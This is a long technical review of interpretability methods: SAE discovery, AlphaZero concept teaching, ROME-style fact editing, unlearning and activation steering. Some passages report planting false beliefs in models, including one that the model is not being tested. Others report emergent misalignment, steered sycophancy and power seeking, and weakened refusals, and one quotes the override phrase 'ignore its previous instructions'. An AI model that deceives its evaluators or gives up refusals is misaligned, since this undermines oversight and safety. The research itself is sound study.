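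The positive half has more new applications than decisive tests. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses SAEs to find telltale features of AI-written text, which make strong classifiers. Social scientists have also started to deal with the statistical problems. A search through thousands of latents can produce chance matches, as the scan of the dead salmon did, so *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines the search with formal tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers account for other variables when they select latents. Without that adjustment, a phrase might seem to predict illness only because it is more common among older patients.

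Simpler methods can make discoveries too. SAEs helped the DeepMind team notice that only the harmless prompts in its training data contained questions, so a probe could have learned to look for question marks. The team removed such differences before comparing methods, which probably helped the ordinary probes as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found through SAE latents that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and checking where it responded most strongly. An SAE still has the advantage of separating many features at once, whereas a probe combines them into one score.

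For most text analysis, the strongest alternative to SAEs is probably a language model that reads the data and suggests hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash for this comparison, and newer models have since overtaken it, so SAEs may look better in their study than they would against current models. SAEs can also find only what is in their dictionary. The SAE in that study had 65,536 latents but labels for only 61,521, possibly because Goodfire, which made it, had removed many harmful features before release. A developer using it to look for harmful behaviour would miss the removed features.

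### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

A harder test of discovery is whether people can learn something new from a network. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that its network contains many human chess concepts even though it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network that humans lack.

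They didn't use an SAE. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and selects the most promising one. The researchers assumed that a concept often explains the choice, and looked for a direction v along which the activations of the chosen continuation, z⁺, score at least as high as those of a rejected one, z⁻, at every step t:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for all t

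Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps v simple by pushing most of its entries to zero. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed. The researchers used several rejected continuations for each position so that v was less likely to fit by chance. They also tested the approach on known strategic themes. A longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that the inequalities held for 92% of new examples in one late layer.

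Most of the directions the researchers found were useless or familiar, so they filtered them in three ways. First, they searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Second, they tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves for the concept, trained it on examples, and dropped the concept if this version didn't improve more on new examples than a copy trained on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Third, they kept only directions that they could rebuild more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games, which removed 27.1% of those left.

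Four elite grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each was tested on three or four concepts, starting with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, without a description of the concepts. Afterward, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

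| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal. This provoked a pawn advance that weakened Black's king, and AlphaZero then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying and two afterwards.

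Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but this standard error looks too small. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11 puzzles, so with eight gains and two losses the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven, which is still encouraging but much less conclusive.

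The larger problem is that no comparison group of grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions. The participants may have learned to expect surprising moves in the puzzles, or become better at guessing AlphaZero's general style. The researchers acknowledge the first possibility but think it is less likely to affect players at this level. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, the researchers did include a random-position control, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is stronger for the program than for people.

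The evidence that the concepts are new is also indirect. The filter compares AlphaZero's activations on its own games with those on human games, and doesn't search the chess literature. Grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", but the researchers acknowledge that individual elements were already familiar. AlphaZero's developer ran the study and used AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers. The grandmasters' results provide an outside check on whether people can learn to choose those moves, but not on whether learning the concepts helps them win more games.

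### Biology and medicine

The case for searching without labels is strong in biology, because nobody can list in advance everything a network might have learned from millions of proteins or genomes. Peng and colleagues describe a study that trained SAEs on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. Some latents predicted properties such as thermostability, a protein's ability to keep its shape when heated. Peng and colleagues also cite similar work on the genome model Evo 2 by its developers.

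If a latent predicts thermostability in existing data, that shows it contains relevant information, much as a successful probe would. It doesn't show that the amino acids that activate the latent make the protein stable, because related proteins share many features unrelated to heat. Peng and colleagues therefore call their results hypotheses. To test one, a laboratory would have to change those amino acids and measure whether the protein still holds its shape.

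In medicine, Peng and colleagues mainly propose questions, such as which symptoms in patients' records predict how an illness will develop. They also suggest using SAEs to detect when an accurate medical model relies on something irrelevant, as has happened repeatedly. For example, a model might identify which hospital took a scan and use that to predict how ill the patient is. A disease marker found with an SAE could reflect the same kind of shortcut, so researchers would need to confirm it in patients from hospitals outside the original data before doctors relied on it.

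## Correcting facts by editing weights

Developers sometimes know of a specific error in a model, such as naming a company's previous chief executive as the current one. Retraining the model to fix one answer is expensive, and training it briefly on the correct answer can disturb other knowledge. Model editing is meant to avoid both problems by changing only a small share of the weights.

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly as a tool for studying how models store facts. It became a standard example of interpretability leading to a practical technique because the researchers first looked for where a model stores a fact and then changed the weights there.

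### Locating a fact

Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers the model looks up for the tokens in "The Space Needle". The model now usually gets the answer wrong.
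3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish.

The score for that activation is how much of the right answer it brings back:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, one activation restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Adding noise to the subject's name in prompts about 1,000 facts lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, gave the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the neurons' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads. Meng and colleagues concluded that neurons in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later carries those facts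 to the end of the prompt.

### Writing in a new value

A layer's neurons sit between two weight matrices. The first determines how strongly each neuron fires, and the second, W, turns those strengths into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of firing strengths at the last token of the subject's name, and the value Wk is the information the layer retrieves about the subject.

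To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key and a new value. It gets k by averaging the firing strengths over a set of short random passages that end in "The Space Needle". It finds the new value v by gradient descent, looking for an output that would make the model answer "Paris" while hardly changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Then it changes the matrix:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

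Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W′ is the edited matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C records which keys are common in ordinary text. It equals KKᵀ, where each column of K is a key, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Λ is the new value minus the old one, v − Wk, divided by a number that makes W′k equal Wk + (v − Wk), which is v.

Suppose keys and values have only two entries, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so that every key initially returns itself. We want the key k = (1, 0) to return v = (0, 1). The gap v − Wk is (−1, 1) and the divisor is 1, so Λ is (−1, 1). The edited matrix W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

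| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partial overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit works, and the key at right angles to k is unaffected. But the third key has an overlap of 0.6 with k, so the edit has the side effect of moving that fact's value by 0.6 times the gap.

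C⁻¹ is meant to reduce this kind of damage. If (0.6, 0.8) were far more common in ordinary text than any other key, C⁻¹ would adjust the edit so that this key's value hardly changed, but the rarer key (0, 1) would then return about (0.75, 0.25) instead of (0, 1). Real keys have thousands of entries, which leaves much more room to avoid overlaps, but the keys of related subjects may still be similar. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the unwanted side effects of edits mainly to such correlations between a model's internal representations.

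ROME did well in its first tests. Meng and colleagues built a dataset of false statements, CounterFact, and edited them into GPT-2 XL one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answer should not have changed, the right answer was still the more probable one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer scored 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

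These scores are lenient because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, and the model may assign a higher probability to some third answer. A successful edit can also lead the model to make up other facts. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

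If causal tracing shows where to edit a fact, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had learned. For each fact, they compared a layer's tracing score with the success of an edit at that layer.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" found almost no relationship between how strongly causal tracing linked a fact to a layer and how well editing that layer changed the fact. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, yet editing the usual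 layers still changed those facts.

ROME may have left little for tracing to predict, since it scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and several other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. On average, the choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation in results, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the model gathers in others.

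Causal tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. ROME's formula is based on an idea from earlier research, that neurons act as a store of keys and values. So a general picture of how models recall facts probably helped researchers design the method, but finding where a model keeps a particular fact doesn't help anyone edit it, and people can skip that step. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, tests edits to moral judgements using the default layer in a popular editing toolkit, without any tracing.

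The result also weakens a common test of interpretability claims, in which researchers change a component and, if the behaviour changes, conclude that the component is responsible for it. If an edit works in nearly every layer, its success in one layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there.

### What should follow from an edited fact

When Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, he also changes leagues and probably his country of residence. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. They wrote six kinds of test, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling:

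- The new sibling should also have Prince as a sibling.
- The model should be able to give the profession of Prince's sibling.
- It should know the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- The edit should apply to Prince's full name, Prince Rogers Nelson.
- Prince should keep his existing siblings.
- His mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. Even so, ROME and two other methods that change weights answered an average of 38% to 66% of these questions correctly, depending on the model and the set of facts. They were nearly always right when a question used another name for the subject, but did much worse on logical consequences of the edit. When ROME failed on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the model gave its old answer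 about a fifth of the time, but more often it avoided answering or produced something wrong or irrelevant.

Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with the new fact, in the form "Imagine that …". On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The comparison favours prompting in one respect, because the researchers always supplied the relevant fact, while a deployed system would have to find it. All the models in the study are old and small by current standards, and ROME did better on the larger ones.

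Later work found failures on even simpler questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to output that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English instead of French. The edited models also completed the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tested failed on such negated prompts in all four datasets.

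Models of this size (7 or 8 billion parameters) may handle negation poorly anyway. But when Liu and colleagues edited the models with the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English, the models still tended to say that it was. The methods also did much worse when the model had to judge the edited statement true or false. These results suggest that an edit often creates little more than an association between a name and a word. This can happen with ROME because its objective rewards the model for producing the new answer when it is given the name, and includes no examples where that answer would be wrong.

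### When the model writes its own answer

Papers on editing commonly report success rates above 90%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether these rates hold when people ask an edited model ordinary questions. They collected 19,249 questions from three existing datasets and edited each model to correct the answers it got wrong. Across three models, six editing methods averaged about 96% with the usual scoring, but 38.9% when the same edits were scored realistically.

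The usual scoring differs in four ways. First, it tests the model on exactly the prompt used for the edit, without the instructions that normally come before a question. Second, it uses teacher forcing, which means the evaluator supplies the correct earlier words of the answer while the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets the first name wrong, the evaluator still supplies "Horacio" before the model predicts the surname. Third, it cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. Fourth, it gives credit for partly correct answers.

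Scoring only the start of an edited model's answer hides many errors. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual scoring would keep only the first two words, which match the target. After editing with ROME, Llama 3 8B was right 78.3% of the time when the researchers cut its answers to the target's length and 55.6% when they let it finish.

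Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B. MEND uses a second network to compute the weight changes, while GRACE and WISE store the edits in extra modules.

| Method | One edit, usual scoring | One edit, realistic scoring | 1,000 edits, realistic scoring | Unrelated knowledge kept after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
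| Fine-tuning | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT, a successor to ROME | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

A single ROME edit corrected the mistake in more than half of these cases, but 1,000 edits ruined the model. Fine-tuning kept most of its corrections but destroyed nearly all the unrelated knowledge in the test. GRACE preserved that knowledge but corrected almost nothing. None of the six methods would have worked well enough to maintain a real product.

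### Thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time and requires the layer to return the new value exactly. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can handle many facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, MEMIT drops the exact requirement and looks for the best compromise:

loss = λ₁‖W′K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖W′K₀ − V₀‖²

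K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and new values for all the edits, and K₀ and V₀ contain existing knowledge that should stay the same. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part matters. The best W′ has an exact formula, so finding it doesn't require more training. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that MEMIT took about nine hours to make 10,000 edits on GPT-J, or roughly three seconds each.

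Corrections usually arrive over time, and applying them one by one can degrade the model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that as edits to GPT-J accumulated, the model forgot earlier edits and other facts, slowly at first and then abruptly. AlphaEdit, a popular later method, limits each change to directions that existing keys hardly use. It withstands more edits than MEMIT, but *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that both fail after about 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B.

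Their explanation is that small changes pile up. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the size of the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit also protects the keys of earlier ones, as AlphaEdit does, growth is at most logarithmic. Solving for all the edits together keeps the size within a fixed limit. Liu and colleagues therefore derived a way to apply edits singly and still end up with the weights that a joint solution would give. Their rule simplifies to:

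W_new = W + λ₁(v − Wk)(A⁻¹k)ᵀ

This closely resembles ROME's formula, but A combines the keys of existing knowledge with those of every edit so far, including the new one. The method must take each key and value from the original model, not the edited one. The result matches the joint solution exactly only if the edits to different layers don't depend on one another, and rounding errors can build up.

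On Qwen3 8B, 91.3% of the CounterFact edits still worked after 10,000 had been made one at a time. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. This is a large improvement on earlier methods. But the edits carried over to only 49% of paraphrases, and the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 8.8%, having already been only 11.3% after 1,000 edits. CounterFact checks for side effects on subjects similar to the edited ones, so the damage may be concentrated there, where a general test like MMLU wouldn't detect it. The 91.3% can't be compared with the realistic scores in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, because it only measures whether the new answer is the most probable one.

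The most scalable result comes from improving fine-tuning, the baseline against which specialised editing methods are compared. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, noticed that editing researchers had been training a model on one fact until the model learned it before moving to the next, so each new fact could overwrite the previous ones. They returned to the standard procedure, which makes repeated passes through all the facts in small batches, and searched systematically for the best weights to train. Their method handled 100,000 edits and worked on models with up to 72 billion parameters, without loss of general ability. They describe both figures as ten times beyond earlier practice. Much of the apparent advantage of specialised editing may therefore have come from comparing it with badly run fine-tuning.

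### Alternatives to editing

A developer with a list of corrected facts can also store them in a database and add the relevant ones to the prompt, which is called retrieval. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) compared these approaches on a large stream of factual updates. Retrieval did far better than specialised editing methods, but it takes more compute per query because the system has to search the database and the model has to read more text. Among methods that add no compute per query, simple continued fine-tuning beat advanced editing methods once there were many updates. Retrieval also makes it easy to inspect or remove a correction.

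Prompting and retrieval are less suitable when the model has to accept a fact as its own knowledge. Safety researchers sometimes need this, for example to make a model believe that it isn't being tested. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three ways of planting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the fact as true. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

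Slocum and colleagues checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it stuck to the fact when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on both. The prompted model used the fact but often abandoned it under pressure. The fine-tuned model usually did well on both, except with facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. AlphaEdit may have been at a disadvantage, since it is built for single statements and the researchers had to split each detailed story into many. But someone correcting a real fact would also want the model to update what follows from it.

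Fine-tuning on synthetic documents has since become a common way to plant facts for safety research, according to Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. The method needs a new training run for each set of facts, and in their tests it also made a small model worse at telling real things from invented ones. They instead trained a single model to accept whatever fact appears in a special part of its prompt. This avoided most of the damage, but the model gave up its false beliefs more easily when challenged.

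These two studies used interpretability to check what a model believes. Slocum and colleagues used probes to test whether a model represents a planted fact the same way it represents true ones. Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" in the model's activations while it answered. Neither study needed to know where the model stores the fact. For correcting facts, reading activations to check a belief currently looks more useful than editing weights to create one.

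None of these studies reports that a company has used ROME or its successors to correct facts in a deployed model. Even Orgad and colleagues, who rate editing methods highly, describe targeted changes to a model's components in general as "not yet fully practical". Because editing is fast, it could still be attractive for an urgent correction to a model that can't use retrieval. Before relying on the edit, a developer would need to test whether the correction holds in freely written answers, whether the model also gets the consequences of the new fact right, and whether facts about similar subjects have stayed the same.

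### Removing knowledge

A developer may also want to delete a fact, such as a private address or a step in making a weapon, which researchers call unlearning. The goal is then to lower the probability of the true answer instead of raising that of a new one. Hase and colleagues tested this and found causal tracing of little help in choosing where to erase a fact. Another approach is to fine-tune the model on documents containing plausible falsehoods, so that it gives a wrong answer in place of the dangerous one.

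Deletion is harder than correction because someone may be trying to get the information back, and they need only one question that still retrieves it. A correction is useful if it works for most of the ways people ask. ROME and MEMIT edits can miss some questions because these methods treat "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate associations, and changing one leaves the other in place. A model edited to withhold a named person's address might still name the person who lives at that address.

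## Changing a model's behaviour

Flattery can affect a model's answers on any subject, so a developer has to shift a general tendency rather than correct a single wrong answer. Steering can do this without changing the model's weights, so the developer can adjust the strength of the steering between conversations or switch it off.

### Building a steering vector

A common recipe comes from work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025 in research with Anthropic, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) describe the procedure in *Steer Like the LLM*. For flattery, it would go like this:

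1. Write five instructions that ask for flattery, five that ask for the opposite, and 20 questions.
2. Combine every instruction with every question, and have the model answer each combination ten times. This gives 1,000 answers of each kind.
3. Have another language model score the answers, and discard any that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction.
4. Apply the difference-of-means method to the activations at one layer, subtracting the average for the unflattering answers from the average for the flattering ones. The result is the steering vector, v.

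To steer, the developer drops the instructions, gives the model an ordinary prompt, and replaces each activation h at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α makes the model flatter more, and a negative α makes it flatter less.

Researchers choose the layer and the steering strength α mostly by trial and error. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, kept the setting that produced the trait most strongly with an average coherence of at least 75, and then refined α in steps of 0.1. A search over five layers and six strengths takes about 13 hours on a GPU for each trait, according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026).

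### Why stronger steering damages the text

Suppose a developer wants blunter feedback and adds a bluntness vector, multiplied by α, just before the model picks its next word. The model has written "Your plan is", and we consider only three next words. Their scores are 2 for "promising", 1 for "flawed" and −3 for "no", which would be ungrammatical here. Each unit of α adds 0 to the score for "promising", 1 to the score for "flawed" and 2 to the score for "no", the bluntest word. The model converts each score s into a probability by dividing exp(s) by the sum of exp(s) over all three words.

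| α | "promising" | "flawed" | "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| 4 | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 12% | 88% |

At low strengths, the vector has the intended effect. Beyond a certain strength, it outweighs the model's knowledge of grammar, and the model outputs the word most associated with bluntness whether or not it fits the sentence. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses mathematically how α changes next-word probabilities for difference-of-means vectors.

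Other abilities get worse for a similar reason. If v has an overlap of 0.1 with a direction the model uses in arithmetic, an α of 2 shifts the activation by 0.2 along that direction, and an α of 10 shifts it by 1.

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tested 224 combinations of layer and strength for steering a model's fictional prose between calm and storm, and found the same trade-off. Strong steering in the middle layers gave the most control, but coherence fell as strength rose. Moving the prose from calm to storm was also easier than the reverse.

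Moderate steering can leave a model's general abilities mostly intact. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which steering at strengths of +1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points. It also cites evidence that steering vectors often work poorly on reworded prompts and push some answers in the wrong direction. The average result can therefore improve even when some conversations get worse.

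### How steering compares with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench* to compare steering with ordinary methods. They used two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples. The steered model then had to work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions.

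A language model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, while an answer that scores zero on any scale gets 0. This stops a method from winning by repeating the concept and ignoring the question. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on five instructions and tested it on five others. They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in existing text.

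| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which trains small changes to activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
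| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored almost four times as high as the difference of means. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the simple directions hardly improved, so its lead grew. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that tracks a concept well may be of little use for making the model produce it.

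The benchmark has weaknesses. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that concepts taken from SAE latents are often very fine-grained, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels probably explain part of the SAEs' low score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This objection matters when judging how good the directions are, but not to a developer choosing a method, who benefits from that training anyway.

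### What later work changed

Jørgensen and Hansen found that steering with SAEs works much better when their latents are better labelled. They matched latents to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the latents that seemed most able to affect the output. Steering with these latents worked nearly as well as LoRA, though less well than prompting. But they kept only the 50 best matches in each run, so a developer who needs a particular concept may not find a latent for it.

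Heyman and Vandeputte got further by studying what a prompt does inside the model. They took answers that a model had written under an instruction and compared its activations on the same text with and without that instruction. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a small function to set the strength for each token:

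h′ = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

Training sets w, b and v so that the steered activations match those of the prompted model. With this change at every layer, the method scored 1.120 on one of the 9B tests in AxBench, compared with 1.075 for prompting. On the 2B model, it scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for prompting.

This is a good example of studying a model's internals leading to a better tool. But a version trained in the same way with a constant strength scored 1.053 on the 9B test, so most of the gain over simple directions didn't come from varying the strength.

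*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changed the comparison again by counting more side effects. It tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, measuring knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests as well as fluency and relevance. Any steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also caused more side effects overall. The table gives some of the results for the 2B model, all scored from 0 to 2.

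| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

A developer who wants the strongest effect might still prefer Heyman and Vandeputte's method. The overall comparison also gives eleven kinds of side effect equal weight, which won't suit every application. The difference of means looks like a poor choice here under any weighting, because it had the weakest effect and, outside English, the largest loss of relevance.

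All of these results come from two small, old models. Newer models may follow prompts better, which would favour prompting, but these experiments are not enough to estimate the size of prompting's advantage.

### When steering is still worth using

Some behaviours are hard to get with a prompt. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did, and also did better for sycophancy and power seeking. Steering did 40 to 60 points worse than prompting at making a model play a doctor or Marie Curie. Prompting may be less effective for hallucination because developers train models not to make things up, and the prompt works against that training. Producing a bad trait on purpose helps researchers study it or test a detector for it.

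Steering also helps when the model would react to the instruction itself. Telling a model "this is not a test" raises the subject of tests, whereas a steering vector like the one Anthropic's researchers used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds no text for the model to interpret. A user therefore can't cancel the vector by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, although other text in the conversation can still influence the behaviour.

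A developer can also combine steering with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether models followed instructions about format, such as a required number of sections. Adding steering to the prompt raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5%, but its coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.1%, and its coherence hardly changed.

### Using persona vectors in training

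Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developer intended. In one case, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began giving malevolent answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Ideally, a developer would notice such a problem in the data before training, or stop the model from learning it.

Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors for both tasks. To screen data, the developer runs the training examples through the model before fine-tuning and measures how far the activations for each answer lie along a persona vector, such as the one for flattery. The developer then examines examples with unusually high scores more closely.

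*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports discouraging results from using trait directions to screen training data. The researchers compared two datasets that taught a model the same false facts in different ways, one of which they associated with misalignment. They scored both along eight trait directions in Qwen3.6-27B, all of which had perfectly separated held-out examples of their traits. The suspect dataset scored consistently higher only for sycophancy. For evil and callousness, the other dataset scored higher on three of the facts for each trait, so screening for evil could have pointed to the wrong data. The researchers also note that screening can't flag a kind of failure nobody has anticipated.

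Chen and colleagues use a method they call preventative steering to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. They add the vector for that trait during training and remove it afterwards. Suppose the training answers require an activation of 5 along the flattery direction, and the model currently produces 1. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce the missing 4. If the developer adds 4 during training, the weights don't need to change, and the activation returns to 1 when the developer removes the vector.

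Preventative steering works less neatly in practice. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the models scored 89% to 100% for the trait they had learned. The table shows how much of the trait remained at the strongest steering setting, and how often models trained on the hallucination data complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

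| Model | Sycophancy with steering | Hallucination with steering | Harmful requests answered without steering | Harmful requests answered with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector reduced harmful answers far more than it reduced hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and that steering mostly counteracted this. Steering did not always reduce harmful answers. When they steered against sycophancy, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Qwen2.5 14B complied with more unsafe prompts on one safety test but did slightly better on another.

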